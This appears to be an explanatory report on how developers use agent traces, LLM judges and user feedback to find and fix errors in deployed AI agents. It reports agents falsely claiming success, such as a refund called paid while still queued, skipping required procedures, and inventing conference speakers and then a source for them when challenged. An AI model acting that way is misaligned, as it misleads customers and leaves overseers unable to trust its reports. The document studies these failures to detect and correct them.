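# Using logs and user feedback to detect and correct errors in deployed AI agents

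## How the error-correction loop works

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a search engine, a database or a code editor. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and look things up in internal documents. The ordinary software around the model, which engineers call the harness, supplies instructions, runs the tool calls, keeps the memory and controls what the model sees at each step. Users always interact with the model and harness together, and developers test them together, according to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

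Deployed agents make mistakes that their developers did not foresee. Developers and operators correct these mistakes in a repeating loop. They keep logs (any stored record of the agent's activity in real use) and collect user feedback on the results. They use both to find errors, work out the causes, make a change and check whether it helped.

### Failure without a crash

An agent can fail while everything around it runs normally, unlike an ordinary program, which stops when it crashes and usually produces a message showing where. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) uses the term "silent failure" for a run that ends with the work unfinished but produces no error message, error code or unusual delay.

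Standard monitoring tools miss such failures because they count a request as a success if the server answers in reasonable time with HTTP 200, the web's code for a request that went through. *FailureAtlas* (2026) gives the example of an intermediate server that drops one of the user's messages before it reaches the model. The model invents a correctly formatted answer, and the monitor logs a success.

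*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent incidents over eight weeks in a personal-assistant agent that Wu built and runs. In one, a malformed character in scraped text broke a request, and a logging fault put the resulting error messages where the agent kept its research notes. The model, which was supposed to find themes in those notes, wrote up a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a site that hosts AI models), and the system sent this to the user as a routine digest. Each component had worked as designed, and every automated test passed; the system had 4,286 tests by the end of the study. Wu estimates that a person reading the output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures. This estimate comes from one system with one operator and excludes faults that the tests caught, so it is weak evidence of how useful tests are in general.

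### What counts as an error

An error is a result or action that fails the task, is false, or breaks an instruction or rule the agent was meant to follow.

False answers are the most familiar kind of error. Sentry's *Reading the agent traces is how you make the call* (2026), a post from a software-monitoring company, describes an agent that helped people plan their time at a conference. When asked about famous speakers, the agent called a tool that returns only the conference's subject tracks, then named Sam Altman, Jensen Huang and a "Founder of Stability AI" who does not exist. When challenged, it replied that the tool had supplied the names. The trace, the ordered record of one agent run, showed a successful tool call, so the answer looked well founded to anyone who did not read what the call returned.

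One example of a wrong action comes from Wu's system, where the agent saved a "task complete" note under a filename that the harness reserved for a control signal. For the next 13 hours, the signal made the agent answer every message with only a code word, which the harness removed before delivery, so the user received nothing.

An unfinished task is harder to spot when the agent says it has finished. For example, an airline agent tells a customer that a $686 refund has gone through, but the database has no record of it. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 1,730 failed runs on a standard set of test tasks for customer-service agents and classified 616 of them (36%) as false claims of success.

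Finally, an agent can break an instruction and still reach the right result, for example by skipping an identity check before a legitimate refund. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues, who found that agents had violated procedure in 27% to 78% of the runs that a related benchmark had scored as successes.

The error-correction loop needs a standard for judging the agent's behavior, and that standard can be wrong. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which its Opus 4.5 model found a loophole in the airline's policy. The test scored the run as a failure, although the customer got a better outcome. Somebody at the airline would have to decide whether this was an error, based on what the policy was meant to do.

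When a customer would have preferred a shorter or warmer reply, the agent has made an error only if its instructions called for brevity or warmth. This distinction between preferences and errors matters when a team trains an agent on people's choices. In *Agent-in-the-Loop*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Airbnb's customer-support model on the replies that support staff preferred. The model's helpfulness score rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but its citation score, which measures how far its cited sources overlap with the ones a person would cite, fell from 0.123 to 0.109.

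A regression is a fall in quality from one version of an agent to another, caused by a change to the model, the harness or the servers. An error occurs in a single run, so an agent can make errors from its first day without any regression.

A hypothetical online shop has a support agent that handles 100,000 sessions a month. In 4% of them, or 4,000 sessions, the agent makes a material error, meaning one that misinforms the customer, costs them money, or leaves the shop with something to fix. If a rewrite of the agent's instructions raised the rate to 5%, the extra 1,000 sessions with errors each month would be a regression. A real shop would not know the number of sessions with errors in advance and would have to estimate it.

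### The six steps

*AGENTOPS02-BP04 Maintain feedback control loops for continuous improvement*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes a workflow of collecting and sorting signals, analyzing root causes, making a change and validating it. Other versions divide the work differently, but all of it fits into six steps. The table below includes an LLM judge, a language model that a developer prompts to grade or label another model's output or trace.

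| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | The user's request and everything the agent does with it | A stored trace, marked with the agent's version | The harness, automatically |
| Detect | Traces, ratings, complaints | A list of suspect sessions | Users, automated checks, LLM judges, reviewers |
| Diagnose | Suspect sessions and their traces | Confirmed errors, each with a cause | Reviewers who know the business, then engineers |
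| Correct | A cause | A changed instruction, tool, document or model | Engineers, or reviewers where the fix is a written correction |
| Check | The changed agent and a store of past failures | A decision to release or to try again | Automated tests and engineers |
| Watch again | Real sessions on the new version | New traces, and evidence on whether the error has gone | Monitoring software, users, engineers |

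*Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop of this kind that NVIDIA ran on an internal assistant serving more than 30,000 employees. The assistant sends each question to one of seven specialist components, rewords it for searching, finds documents and writes an answer. For every reply, the system stored the question, the specialist chosen, the reworded question, the search results and the prompts. Over three months, users gave 495 thumbs-down ratings. Most gave no reason, so the team had to use the stored records to find out what had gone wrong. "How many vacation days does NVIDIA Canada have?" had gone to the specialist on public holidays instead of the one on company policies. A question about the "RESS planning team" had failed because the rewording step expanded RESS to "Resource" instead of "Real Estate & Site Services".

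The team corrected both components by training smaller models on corrected examples. Engineers can also repair a tool or rewrite an instruction. Another option is coaching, in which a reviewer writes a correction, tied to a past conversation, for the agent to apply in similar situations later. After training the new models, NVIDIA tested them and released them gradually. Shukla and colleagues advise releasing a change to a small group of users first, keeping a way to return to the old version, and continuing to measure accuracy, delay and user feedback afterwards.

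It is less clear how much the assistant improved. In tests, the new router picked the right specialist 96% of the time, the same as the old one, but took about a third as long. Rewording accuracy rose from 73.8% to 77.5%, but another language model had generated the test questions from four real examples. Routing and rewording errors together accounted for less than a tenth of the thumbs-down ratings, and the rest were categorized as "other".

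At Airbnb, Zhao and colleagues had 40 support staff give feedback as they handled cases. The staff chose between two drafted replies, recorded whether they used one and why, scored the sources behind it, and flagged missing knowledge. Human reviewers and an LLM judge then compared these notes with what the staff had sent to customers, and the notes that passed this check were used for retraining. Updates now took weeks instead of three months.

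Checking is the step that teams most often skip, according to AWS. Skipping it is risky because corrections cause errors of their own. In Wu's system, code meant to retry failed operations silently killed twenty of the scripts that used it. Teams usually guard against such errors with regression tests, which are stored cases, often taken from past failures, that each new version must pass.

### Judges, and how to judge them

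An LLM judge is appealing because nobody at the shop will read 100,000 sessions a month. But the judge can make mistakes by flagging sound sessions or passing bad ones, and a single score doesn't distinguish between the two. For example, a judge that never flagged anything would classify 96% of the shop's sessions correctly but find none of the errors.

Suppose instead that the shop's judge flags 5,000 sessions, of which 3,000 contain a material error. Its precision, the share of flagged sessions that contain a material error, is 3,000 out of 5,000, or 60%. Its recall, called sensitivity in some fields, is the share of sessions with material errors that it flags, which is 3,000 out of 4,000, or 75%. Its specificity, the share of error-free sessions that it does not flag, is 94,000 out of 96,000, or about 98%. Two in five flags are false alarms despite the high specificity, because error-free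 sessions far outnumber those with errors.

Real judges can do considerably worse. At NVIDIA, a judge flagged 140 questions as sent to the wrong specialist, but only 32 of them had been, a precision of 23%. (The paper reports a 77% detection rate for routing errors, but by its own counts 77% is the share of flags that were wrong.) Recall can't be calculated from these numbers, because that would have required checking for errors among the questions the judge passed.

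Judges are also particularly bad at catching unfinished tasks that the agent reports as done. Advani asked five models to tell false successes from real ones, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. None scored above 0.65 with any of the prompts, even when given the full task specification. They tended to take a confident closing message as proof that the work was done. Anthropic advises developers to calibrate judges closely against human experts, and to let a judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide.

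### Why tests before release cannot replace the loop

Developers should test first, because tests can find faults before customers encounter them, while most of the loop starts only after someone has encountered one. But Anthropic recommends that a team begin with 20 to 50 simple test tasks "drawn from real failures", which requires some record of those failures. Anthropic has also found that its own tests missed problems that users were reporting.

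One difficulty is that nobody can list in advance what users will ask. The developer of the conference agent added a check that every named speaker appears in the database, but only after seeing the agent invent speakers. Sentry says that nobody writes that test on day one, but acknowledges that developers can catch some of these errors early by asking questions whose answers are not in the data.

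Even tests that resemble real use can miss rare faults. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that most tests before release take place in controlled settings and that a model may respond differently to the same input on different occasions. At the invented shop, a fault that strikes one session in 1,000 at random would spoil 100 sessions a month, but a run of 200 realistic tests would have about an 82% chance of missing it.

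After an agent is tested, shops change their return policies and outside suppliers change the tools it calls. Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark of news questions on which unchanged models lost more than 20 percentage points of accuracy within a few years, even when they could look things up. The harness also changes. In Wu's system, an automated edit added a faulty line to eight scripts. A safety guard responded to the fault by skipping the new validation step in all eight, and every test still passed.

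Wu later reviewed 15 of the incidents to see whether the checks already in place could have caught them. None could have done so fully, and two might have given partial warning. In 12 of the 15, the fault was in an aspect of the system that no one had thought to check. The checks Wu added afterwards would block a repeat, at least in part, in 13 of the 15 cases.

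## What an agent's logs record and what they leave out

NVIDIA's team could explain some of its thumbs-down ratings because the assistant had stored its intermediate steps. With only the questions and answers, the team would have known little more than which users were unhappy. Engineers can diagnose an error only from what the harness recorded while the agent ran, and logs omit much of what matters in a session.

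### One trace, span by span

A trace consists of spans, each of which records one step, such as a model call or a tool call, with its input, output and timing. Spans nest, so the span for a whole agent run contains the spans for its steps.

The table shows a trace from the hypothetical online shop. A customer asks about a refund, and the support agent passes the case to a second agent that handles refunds.

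| Span | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Support agent's run | "I sent the lamp back two weeks ago. Where is my refund?" | The answer in span 9 |
| 2. Model call | Instructions, list of tools, customer's message | A request to look up the order |
| 3. Tool call: look up order | Order 48213 | Lamp, $40, return received, no refund issued |
| 4. Model call | Everything so far | A decision to hand the case over |
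| 5. Handoff: refunds agent's run | "Refund order 48213" | "Refund complete" |
| 6. Model call | The refunds agent's instructions, the handoff message | A request to refund $40 |
| 7. Tool call: issue refund | Order 48213, $40 | "Queued for manual approval" |
| 8. Model call | The tool's output | "Refund complete" |
| 9. Model call | The refunds agent's reply | "We have paid your $40 refund" |

The final answer is false because the refund is still waiting for someone to approve it. The error began in span 8, where the refunds agent wrote "Refund complete" although the tool had returned "Queued for manual approval". The support agent then repeated the claim to the customer. An engineer who read only the support agent's model calls would find nothing wrong. The arguments of a tool call matter as much as its output, because if the agent had mistakenly requested a $400 refund, span 7 would show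 the error even if the final answer left out the amount.

Engineers record handoffs between agents in more than one way. Sentry's *AI agent observability* gives an example in which a research agent hands over to a writing agent through a tool call, and the log nests the writing agent's whole run under that call. Honeycomb, another monitoring company, advises that the calling agent record the handoff and that each agent label its later steps with its own name. Without those labels, a reviewer may not be able to tell which agent made a mistake.

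### The conference assistant's tool output

The conference assistant that invented speakers is a real case in which only the tool's output exposed the error. According to Sentry, the assistant sent each question down one of two paths, "info" or "search". The question about famous speakers went down the info path, where the only data tool, getTracks, returned just an identifier, name, color and description for each track.

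The line "Used Tools: getTracks" in the trace showed no sign of a problem. The developer could check what the tool had returned because the assistant's settings included options to record inputs and outputs, and a conversation identifier.

The trace also helped explain the error. The question had gone down a path with no tool that could answer it, and the model had made up an answer. The developer changed the routing and told the model never to name a session, speaker or affiliation that a tool had not returned. The developer kept the cheap model, judging it good enough for anonymous visitors.

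Reading a tool's output does not expose every false answer. Sentry's guide to agent monitoring describes a hypothetical run in which the agent picks the wrong tool, receives outdated information and summarizes it accurately. The answer matches the output, so a reviewer would have to know that the information was old to catch the error.

### The fields that diagnosis needs

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data. Its conventions for generative AI specify what to call each kind of step and which details to attach. *Inside the LLM Call*, a guide on the project's blog, shows a trace from the coding agent GitHub Copilot, with one span for the agent's run and spans beneath it for the model calls and tool calls.

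The table below lists the details a reviewer is likely to need. The right-hand column draws mainly on the last version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* on the project's main site.

| Detail | Use in diagnosis | Treatment by OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|
| Session identifier | Collect every run from one conversation | Recorded when available |
| Start and end times | Match an error to a release or an outage | Part of every span |
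| Model version | Check whether the model changed | Separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered |
| Agent version | Compare results before and after a change | Recorded when available |
| Instructions | Read what the agent had to follow | Full text optional; no field for a prompt version on the agent-run span |
| Tool arguments and output | Compare the answer with its evidence | Optional |
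| User feedback | Find the run behind a complaint | No dedicated field on the agent-run span |

Recording the requested model and the model that answered in separate fields is useful because a developer may request a general name, such as "gpt-4", and get an answer from a dated version, such as "gpt-4-0613". If the provider starts serving a new version under the same name, the agent's behavior can change while the requested name stays the same.

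The missing field for a prompt version is a problem because developers often change an agent's instructions without changing its model. A team can work around this by giving the agent a new version number whenever anyone edits the instructions. For user feedback, the team can use an evaluation event, which Greptime (2026), a database company, lists among the additions in version 1.38 of the conventions. Honeycomb recommends attaching these events to spans for any quality signal a team wants to track. A thumbs-down could be recorded this way if the feedback button passes on the run's identifier.

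Records of search results have a similar gap. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes it optional to record the documents a search returned. If they are recorded, each entry should include at least an identifier and a relevance score. If the shop edits its returns policy in May, a reviewer who follows an identifier stored in April will find the new text, which may not be the text the agent used. Storing the document's version or its wording would avoid this.

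These conventions are unfinished. According to OpenTelemetry's *Moved* notice, they now have their own repository, and the old pages are no longer maintained. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) dates the move to June 2026 and reports that, as of August 21, the conventions were still marked "Development" in the new repository, which had no official release. Names have also changed between versions and differ between products. For instance, Sentry's guide labels a model call "request", while OpenTelemetry usually calls it "chat". A company that combines traces from several products should check that its searches cover all the names in use.

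### How much happens between messages

Two studies of coding agents show how little of a session is visible in the conversation alone. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) analyzed a sample of 13.5 million GitHub Copilot sessions from 3.2 million users in the United States during the first week of June 2026. The agent started about 87% of the model calls, usually to process what a tool had returned, and users started the rest.

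The paper's own totals support this figure. Each user message starts exactly one model call, and the sample contains 95.1 million user messages and 760.5 million model calls. Users therefore started 12.5% of the calls, and the agent started 87.5%. (The paper is less consistent about tokens, the small chunks of text that models process: its abstract gives 95 trillion, but its table of totals adds up to about 45 trillion.)

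*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues) covers 4,265 sessions with 432,510 tool calls from 43 developers who used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. In an average session, users started 8.9 model calls and tool results started 73.6, so about 89% of the calls came from the agent's own activity. The two studies cover different products and very different groups of users, so the figure is more likely to hold for coding agents generally. An agent that answers customers' questions probably does less between messages.

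Neither dataset showed whether the agents' answers were right. Liu and colleagues collected times, token counts, the names of models and tools, and whether each call succeeded. They did not collect the text of prompts, the models' replies, the code or the arguments of tool calls. The collected fields were enough to identify a group of turns, about 9% of the total, in which tools failed and the agent kept retrying, with a median of 36 model calls per turn. But the same fields would show the conference assistant's run as a successful call to getTracks, followed by an answer of normal length.

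### What happens outside the log

Even a log with the full text of every message and tool result covers only what the harness can observe. When a refund tool returns "paid", the log records that result, but only the payment company's records can confirm that the money arrived. In Wu's system, the harness removed the agent's replies for 13 hours, so a log of the model's output would have made it look as if the user was getting answers. Teams can narrow this gap by recording what the user received and comparing the log with the database or account that the agent was supposed to change.

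The model's reasoning is often missing too. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but the company that runs the model may hide this text or return only a summary. Zhu and colleagues found that the reasoning was encrypted in the logs of both Claude Code and Codex. Codex did report the reasoning's length, 36.8 million tokens, or about 41% of everything its models wrote. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of almost 18,000 coding sessions, includes reasoning for just over 6,600 of them.

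Asking an agent to explain itself afterwards is a poor substitute for a record of its reasoning. When the conference assistant was challenged about speakers it had made up, it made up a source for them too. Without the reasoning, a reviewer can still see what the model received and what it did next, which was enough to find the fault in the conference case.

A log may also fail to show what text the model was given at a given step. When a session grows too long for the model to process, the harness drops or summarizes older messages, which engineers call compaction. Suppose a developer begins a session with "don't touch the payments folder", and the agent edits that folder two hours later. The instruction is in the stored conversation, so the model seems to have ignored it, but the harness may have removed it from the model's input before the edit. Liu and colleagues found compaction in 7.8%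 of Copilot sessions, and it typically removed over 70% of the text the model was reading. These tended to be the longest sessions and accounted for 44% of all tokens.

An agent's logs often leave out what the user did next because it happened elsewhere. GitHub's cloud version of Copilot, which works on tasks developers assign to it, publishes its traces for public projects. According to *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026), the agent has considered only comments that tag it by name since August 2025. A developer who writes "this is wrong" without the tag, or who rewrites the code without commenting, does not start a new session, so the agent's logs end with what looks like finished work.

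*SWE-chat* offers one way to recover this information. It links each session to the code the developer later saved and records who wrote each line, so researchers can check how much of the agent's work was saved. The developers it covers chose to publish their sessions and adopted the recording tool early, so they may not be typical. The shop could similarly link each trace to later refunds, canceled orders and repeat contacts from the same customer.

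Changes in what a company records can also look like changes in how people use an agent. *AgentLogs* (2026) covers sessions of the same cloud agent and contains a spike from November 24 to December 8, 2025, when 35,080 of 54,299 sessions were requests for code review. Such sessions are rare in the rest of the data, although GitHub still offers the feature. Most likely, GitHub briefly counted these requests as agent sessions and then stopped. If an agent's error rate jumps overnight, its operator should check whether the recording changed before attributing the jump to the agent.

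### The cost of keeping everything

Logging the full input of every call takes a lot of space because a model has no memory between calls, so the harness resends the whole conversation each time. OpenTelemetry's optional field for a model's input holds this whole history. In TraceLab, the models' inputs came to 54.9 billion tokens, of which at most 2.34 billion were new. A log that stored every full input would therefore be at least 23 times as large as one that stored each new piece of text once. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 220 gigabytes instead of less than 10, for the work of 43 people. A team that stores each message only once also needs a record of every compaction to work out what the model received.

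Many operators reduce the cost by sampling, or storing only some runs. If the shop keeps a random 1% of its 100,000 monthly sessions, it will have 1,000 traces, of which about 40 contain a material error. This is enough for a rough estimate of the error rate. But when a customer complains about a session, there is a 99% chance that the shop has no trace of it. The sample also has about a 37% chance of containing no example of a fault that affects one session in 1,000.

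When a system decides at the start of a run whether to keep the run's record, the outcome is not yet known. The details that OpenTelemetry says should be available for sampling at that point are the type of operation, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port, none of which indicates whether the answer will be wrong.

The alternative is to hold every trace for a while and then choose which to keep. The shop could store all sessions for two weeks, then keep those with a complaint or a failed tool call, plus a random 1% of the rest. The random sample is essential because the other rules miss silent failures. The conference assistant's run had no failed tool call, and a visitor who believed the answer would not have complained. The shop would also have to keep the random traces separate when estimating its error rate, since it chose the others because something had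 gone wrong.

Privacy is harder to deal with than storage. Customers tell support agents about their health, money and families, and tools return addresses and account details. OpenTelemetry's conventions warn that recorded messages are likely to contain personal information, and its blog guide explains that prompts and tool arguments are not captured by default. An operator who keeps this default will have timings and token counts when a complaint arrives, but no record of what the agent told the customer. Zhu and colleagues made a similar choice when they published TraceLab, removing the text of user messages and tool results and keeping only the character counts. Other researchers can use it to study speed and cost, but they can't check whether a tool's output supported the agent's answer.

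OpenTelemetry lets developers filter or shorten messages before storing them. This protects users but can also remove evidence of errors. A filter that deleted people's names would have removed the invented speakers from the conference assistant's trace, so a reviewer could not have checked them against the tool's output. If the filter instead replaced each name with a consistent code, the reviewer could still see that a person in the answer was absent from the tool's output.

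Another option is to store full text but restrict who can read it and for how long. This slows diagnosis. For example, when Anthropic investigated complaints about its models in 2025, its privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read. It seems reasonable to give engineers more access when a user reports a problem and agrees to share the conversation, but this doesn't help with errors that users fail to notice.

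### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require operators of high-risk systems to keep logs. These systems include many of those used to screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The shop's support agent would not normally count as high-risk.

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and events that the provider and the deployer need in order to monitor the system. (The provider is, roughly, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organization that uses it.) Article 12 lists what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. It doesn't expressly require an agent's log to include the output of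 every tool call, so providers will have to judge whether they can identify risks without those outputs.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Both articles make an exception where other EU or national law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. When one company uses another's agent, each may hold only part of the trace, because each has to keep only the logs it controls.

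Article 72 comes closest to requiring the error-correction loop. Providers must have a written plan for monitoring their systems after sale, and must actively collect and analyze data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime, which may come from deployers or other sources. The purpose is to check that the systems still comply with the Act, which is a narrower goal than finding every error that matters to a user.

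These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law took effect on July 27, 2026, and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules will apply from December 2, 2027, to the uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products EU safety law already regulates.

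## How users signal that an agent has gone wrong

The online shop can store every trace, but its engineers cannot read 100,000 sessions a month. Customers' reactions help them choose which ones to read. Explicit feedback is a judgment the user deliberately submits, such as a thumbs-down or a written report. Implicit feedback is approval or dissatisfaction a developer infers from what the user says or does next, such as rephrasing a question or undoing an edit.

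Both kinds reflect what the user wanted and noticed, which only partly overlaps with whether the agent made an error.

| Signal | What a developer learns | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down | The user disliked a reply | Which part, and whether it was wrong |
| Written report | What the user noticed | Which step caused the problem |
| Correction in conversation | What the user wanted instead | Whether the agent erred or the request was vague |
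| Rephrasing | The reply probably missed the point | What was wrong with it |
| Interrupting a run | The user objected before the end | Which step, and whether the user had a change of mind |
| Undoing an edit | The user did not want the change | Whether it was faulty or merely unwanted |
| Asking for a human | The user does not want to deal with the agent | Whether the agent did anything to cause this |
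| Reopening a case | The problem persisted or came back | Whether the agent's answer was to blame |
| Leaving | The session is over | Whether the user got what they came for |

### Ratings, reports and repeat contacts

A thumbs-down is easy to count but, as NVIDIA's team found, it usually comes without a reason. A customer might also give one because the agent correctly told her that the return period had ended. Another customer, whose $40 refund is stuck in a queue, might give a thumbs-up because the agent wrongly told him that the shop had paid it.

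Written reports contain more information, but many users find them hard to write. *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of how people give feedback to conversational agents, found that users' comments often lacked the detail needed to act on them. One participant said "explaining why [a response is wrong] is hard", and some users started over instead of explaining. Customers also can't see what caused a problem. The customer can write that her refund never arrived, but only the trace shows that the refunds agent misreported "Queued for manual approval".

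Some customers ask for a human in their first message, before the agent has done anything. A request that follows three unhelpful answers is much stronger evidence of an error, so the log should show when in the session the customer asked.

Reopened cases are particularly useful for finding false claims of success, because customers come back when their money doesn't arrive. But this evidence may take days to appear, and if a customer comes back by phone, the shop has to match the call to the original session. A case can also reopen because a bank rejected a payment that the agent had issued correctly.

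### Five categories of feedback in conversation

Users also comment on an agent's work in the conversation itself. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) sort these comments into five categories in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*. The table shows how many of each they found in real chats, alongside invented examples from the shop.

| Category | Example from the shop | Cases found |
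|---|---|---|
| Repeat or rephrase | "I'm asking whether the $40 has reached my card." | 37 |
| Point out an error, with a correction | "No, I returned the lamp, not the rug." | 18 |
| Point out an error, without a correction | "That's wrong." | 13 |
| Ask for clarification | "Are you sure? Has the payment gone through?" | 24 |
| Praise | "Great, thank you!" | 9 |

The cases come from the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with 25 language models. Removing non-English and offensive conversations left 223, of which 77 (35%) contained feedback. A second annotator also labeled part of the sample. The two annotators agreed on whether a message contained feedback with a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Where both saw feedback, they chose the same category 79% of the time.

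A correction is the most useful of these to a developer because it contains what the user believes is the right answer. "That's wrong" marks a reply as suspect but doesn't show how to fix it. Rephrasing is easy to overlook because it can read like an ordinary question unless the reviewer checks the user's previous message. Don-Yehiya and colleagues count requests for clarification as negative feedback but note that such requests often mean the reply was on the right track.

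These categories treat the user's message as a reaction to the model's last reply. But an agent may make a dozen tool calls before that reply. When the customer writes that she returned the lamp and not the rug, the mistake could be in the order lookup, the handoff or the final message. She might also be correcting an earlier answer.

### How a model extracts feedback from logs

Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model, Mixtral 8x7B, to find this feedback automatically. Their method works as follows:

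1. Discard conversations in which the user wrote only one message, since they contain no reaction to a reply.
2. Give the model the conversation, along with a description and an example of each category. Ask it to copy out the user's words, name the category, and return both in a fixed format that a program can read. The model can also answer that there is no feedback.
3. Run a script that discards any result whose quoted words do not appear in the user's messages, or whose category is not one of the five. This removes quotations that the model made up.
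4. Compare the remaining results with human annotations of the same conversations.

On the hand-annotated sample, the model returned 134 pieces of feedback, of which 58 matched the annotations, for a precision of 43% and a recall of about 58%. It named the right category in only 38 cases. The researchers then ran the method on the full collection and extracted 173,859 pieces of feedback. If the precision was the same, about 99,000 of these would not match a human annotator's judgment.

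Some of the mismatches were debatable. One user told a model, "I am interested to know how you work", and received a general description. The user then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" The extraction model labeled this a request for clarification, but the human annotator considered it a new question.

To use this method on an agent, the shop would also have to attach the run's identifier to each extract, so that an engineer reading the customer's words could find the trace.

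### How much feedback detectors find

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested extraction more thoroughly by annotating every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat, a collection of everyday conversations with GPT models. Two annotators independently labeled about half of the conversations. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 on whether it was positive, negative or neither, and 0.60 on the exact category.

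The table shows how many messages contained feedback at each point in the conversation. It excludes one LMSYS conversation because of a labeling mistake.

| User's message | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

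Later messages probably contain more feedback because satisfied users tend to stop writing. The LMSYS figures are probably higher than they would be for typical chats, because Liu, Zhang and Choi used conversations in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback. The WildChat sample was random but small.

Liu, Zhang and Choi then gave GPT-4o-mini the category definitions with some worked examples, and asked it to label every message. On the fully annotated conversations, its precision was 61.1% and its recall was 35.9%, so it missed nearly two-thirds of the feedback. The precision is also worse than it looks. About 67% of the messages in this test contained feedback, so a detector that flagged messages at random would have had a precision of about 67%. (The paper's tables disagree about this share, since the counts by turn give 83%.)

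The same prompt had a recall of 69% on short excerpts that ended with a message the researchers had chosen because it contained feedback. A developer who tests a detector only on such excerpts will overestimate how much feedback it finds in real logs.

*SWE-chat* used a newer detector on the logs of coding agents. A model called Qwen3.5-9B used the session so far to classify each user message as a correction, a rejection, a report that something did not work, or no pushback against the agent's work. On 100 hand-labeled messages, it correctly identified whether the user was pushing back 79% of the time and chose the right label 67% of the time. Two people working independently agreed on 94% and 89% of messages. GPT-5.4 scored 83% and 74%, but was much more expensive to run because the detector processes the session again for every message.

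These tests all compare a detector's output with the judgments of people who read the conversation afterwards and may misjudge what the user felt. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) instead used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8% followed such a reply.

Saito and colleagues scored each detector by its average precision across all levels of recall. Random guessing would score 17.8%, the best detectors scored about 33%, and a prompted GPT-5.1 scored about 26%. Users' messages therefore contain some evidence of dissatisfaction, but often too little to identify which users are dissatisfied.

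Context sometimes made dissatisfaction easier to recognize. One user wrote only "SHORTER", which was clearer alongside the user's previous message, a request for an Instagram profile text for a watch shop. But GPT-5.1 did worse when it was also given the reply the user was reacting to. Saito and colleagues suggest that it misclassified ordinary changes of subject as dissatisfaction.

### Interruptions, rejections and deleted code

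Coding agents provide more behavioral evidence, because users can stop a run, reject a change or delete code. In the Claude Code sessions that *SWE-chat* covers, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, and in another 45.7% they pushed back after it had finished. In one session, a user asked the agent to update a project's README file, but it began running installation commands instead. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

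Users often interrupt when the agent presents a plan. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the last tool call was the one that ends the planning stage, although this call makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls. These users probably read the plan and redirected the agent before it changed any code. A rejected plan does much less harm than a bad edit, so developers should count the two separately.

The 45.7% figure measures detected pushback, not the rate of agent errors. The detector's instructions count a change of mind, such as "on second thought, skip the tests", as a correction. They also tell the model to lean toward pushback when it is uncertain and the message contains words such as "wrong" or "I said". About one label in five is wrong, so the true share of pushback could be noticeably higher or lower, and the paper cautions against taking the labels at face value.

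Interruption rates also depend on how experienced users are. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an Anthropic study found that new Claude Code users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent act without approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. People who approve each step have less need to interrupt. Interruptions may therefore rise as a product's users gain experience, even if the agent is no worse.

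Deleted code is another possible sign of error. In *SWE-chat*, users saved 59.4% of the code that agents wrote and deleted 29.8%. The agents themselves rewrote most of the rest. In a manual check of 100 deletions, the code did not reappear in any form in 92 cases, so users had rarely just moved it. But they may have deleted working code because they disliked the design or no longer wanted the feature.

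When users keep an agent's code, that is only weak evidence that the code is correct. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the saved code, users kept more of its work (65%) than in other sessions. But that saved code introduced potential security flaws at almost four times the rate of code from sessions where people wrote everything themselves.

Rejections often come without a stated reason. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) examined pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project's maintainers can accept or refuse. In its sample of rejected pull requests from both people and coding agents, 67.9% had no clear reviewer feedback. Some pull requests are closed without any human judgment, because the coding agent Devin automatically withdraws inactive ones.

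### New wishes, silence and misplaced praise

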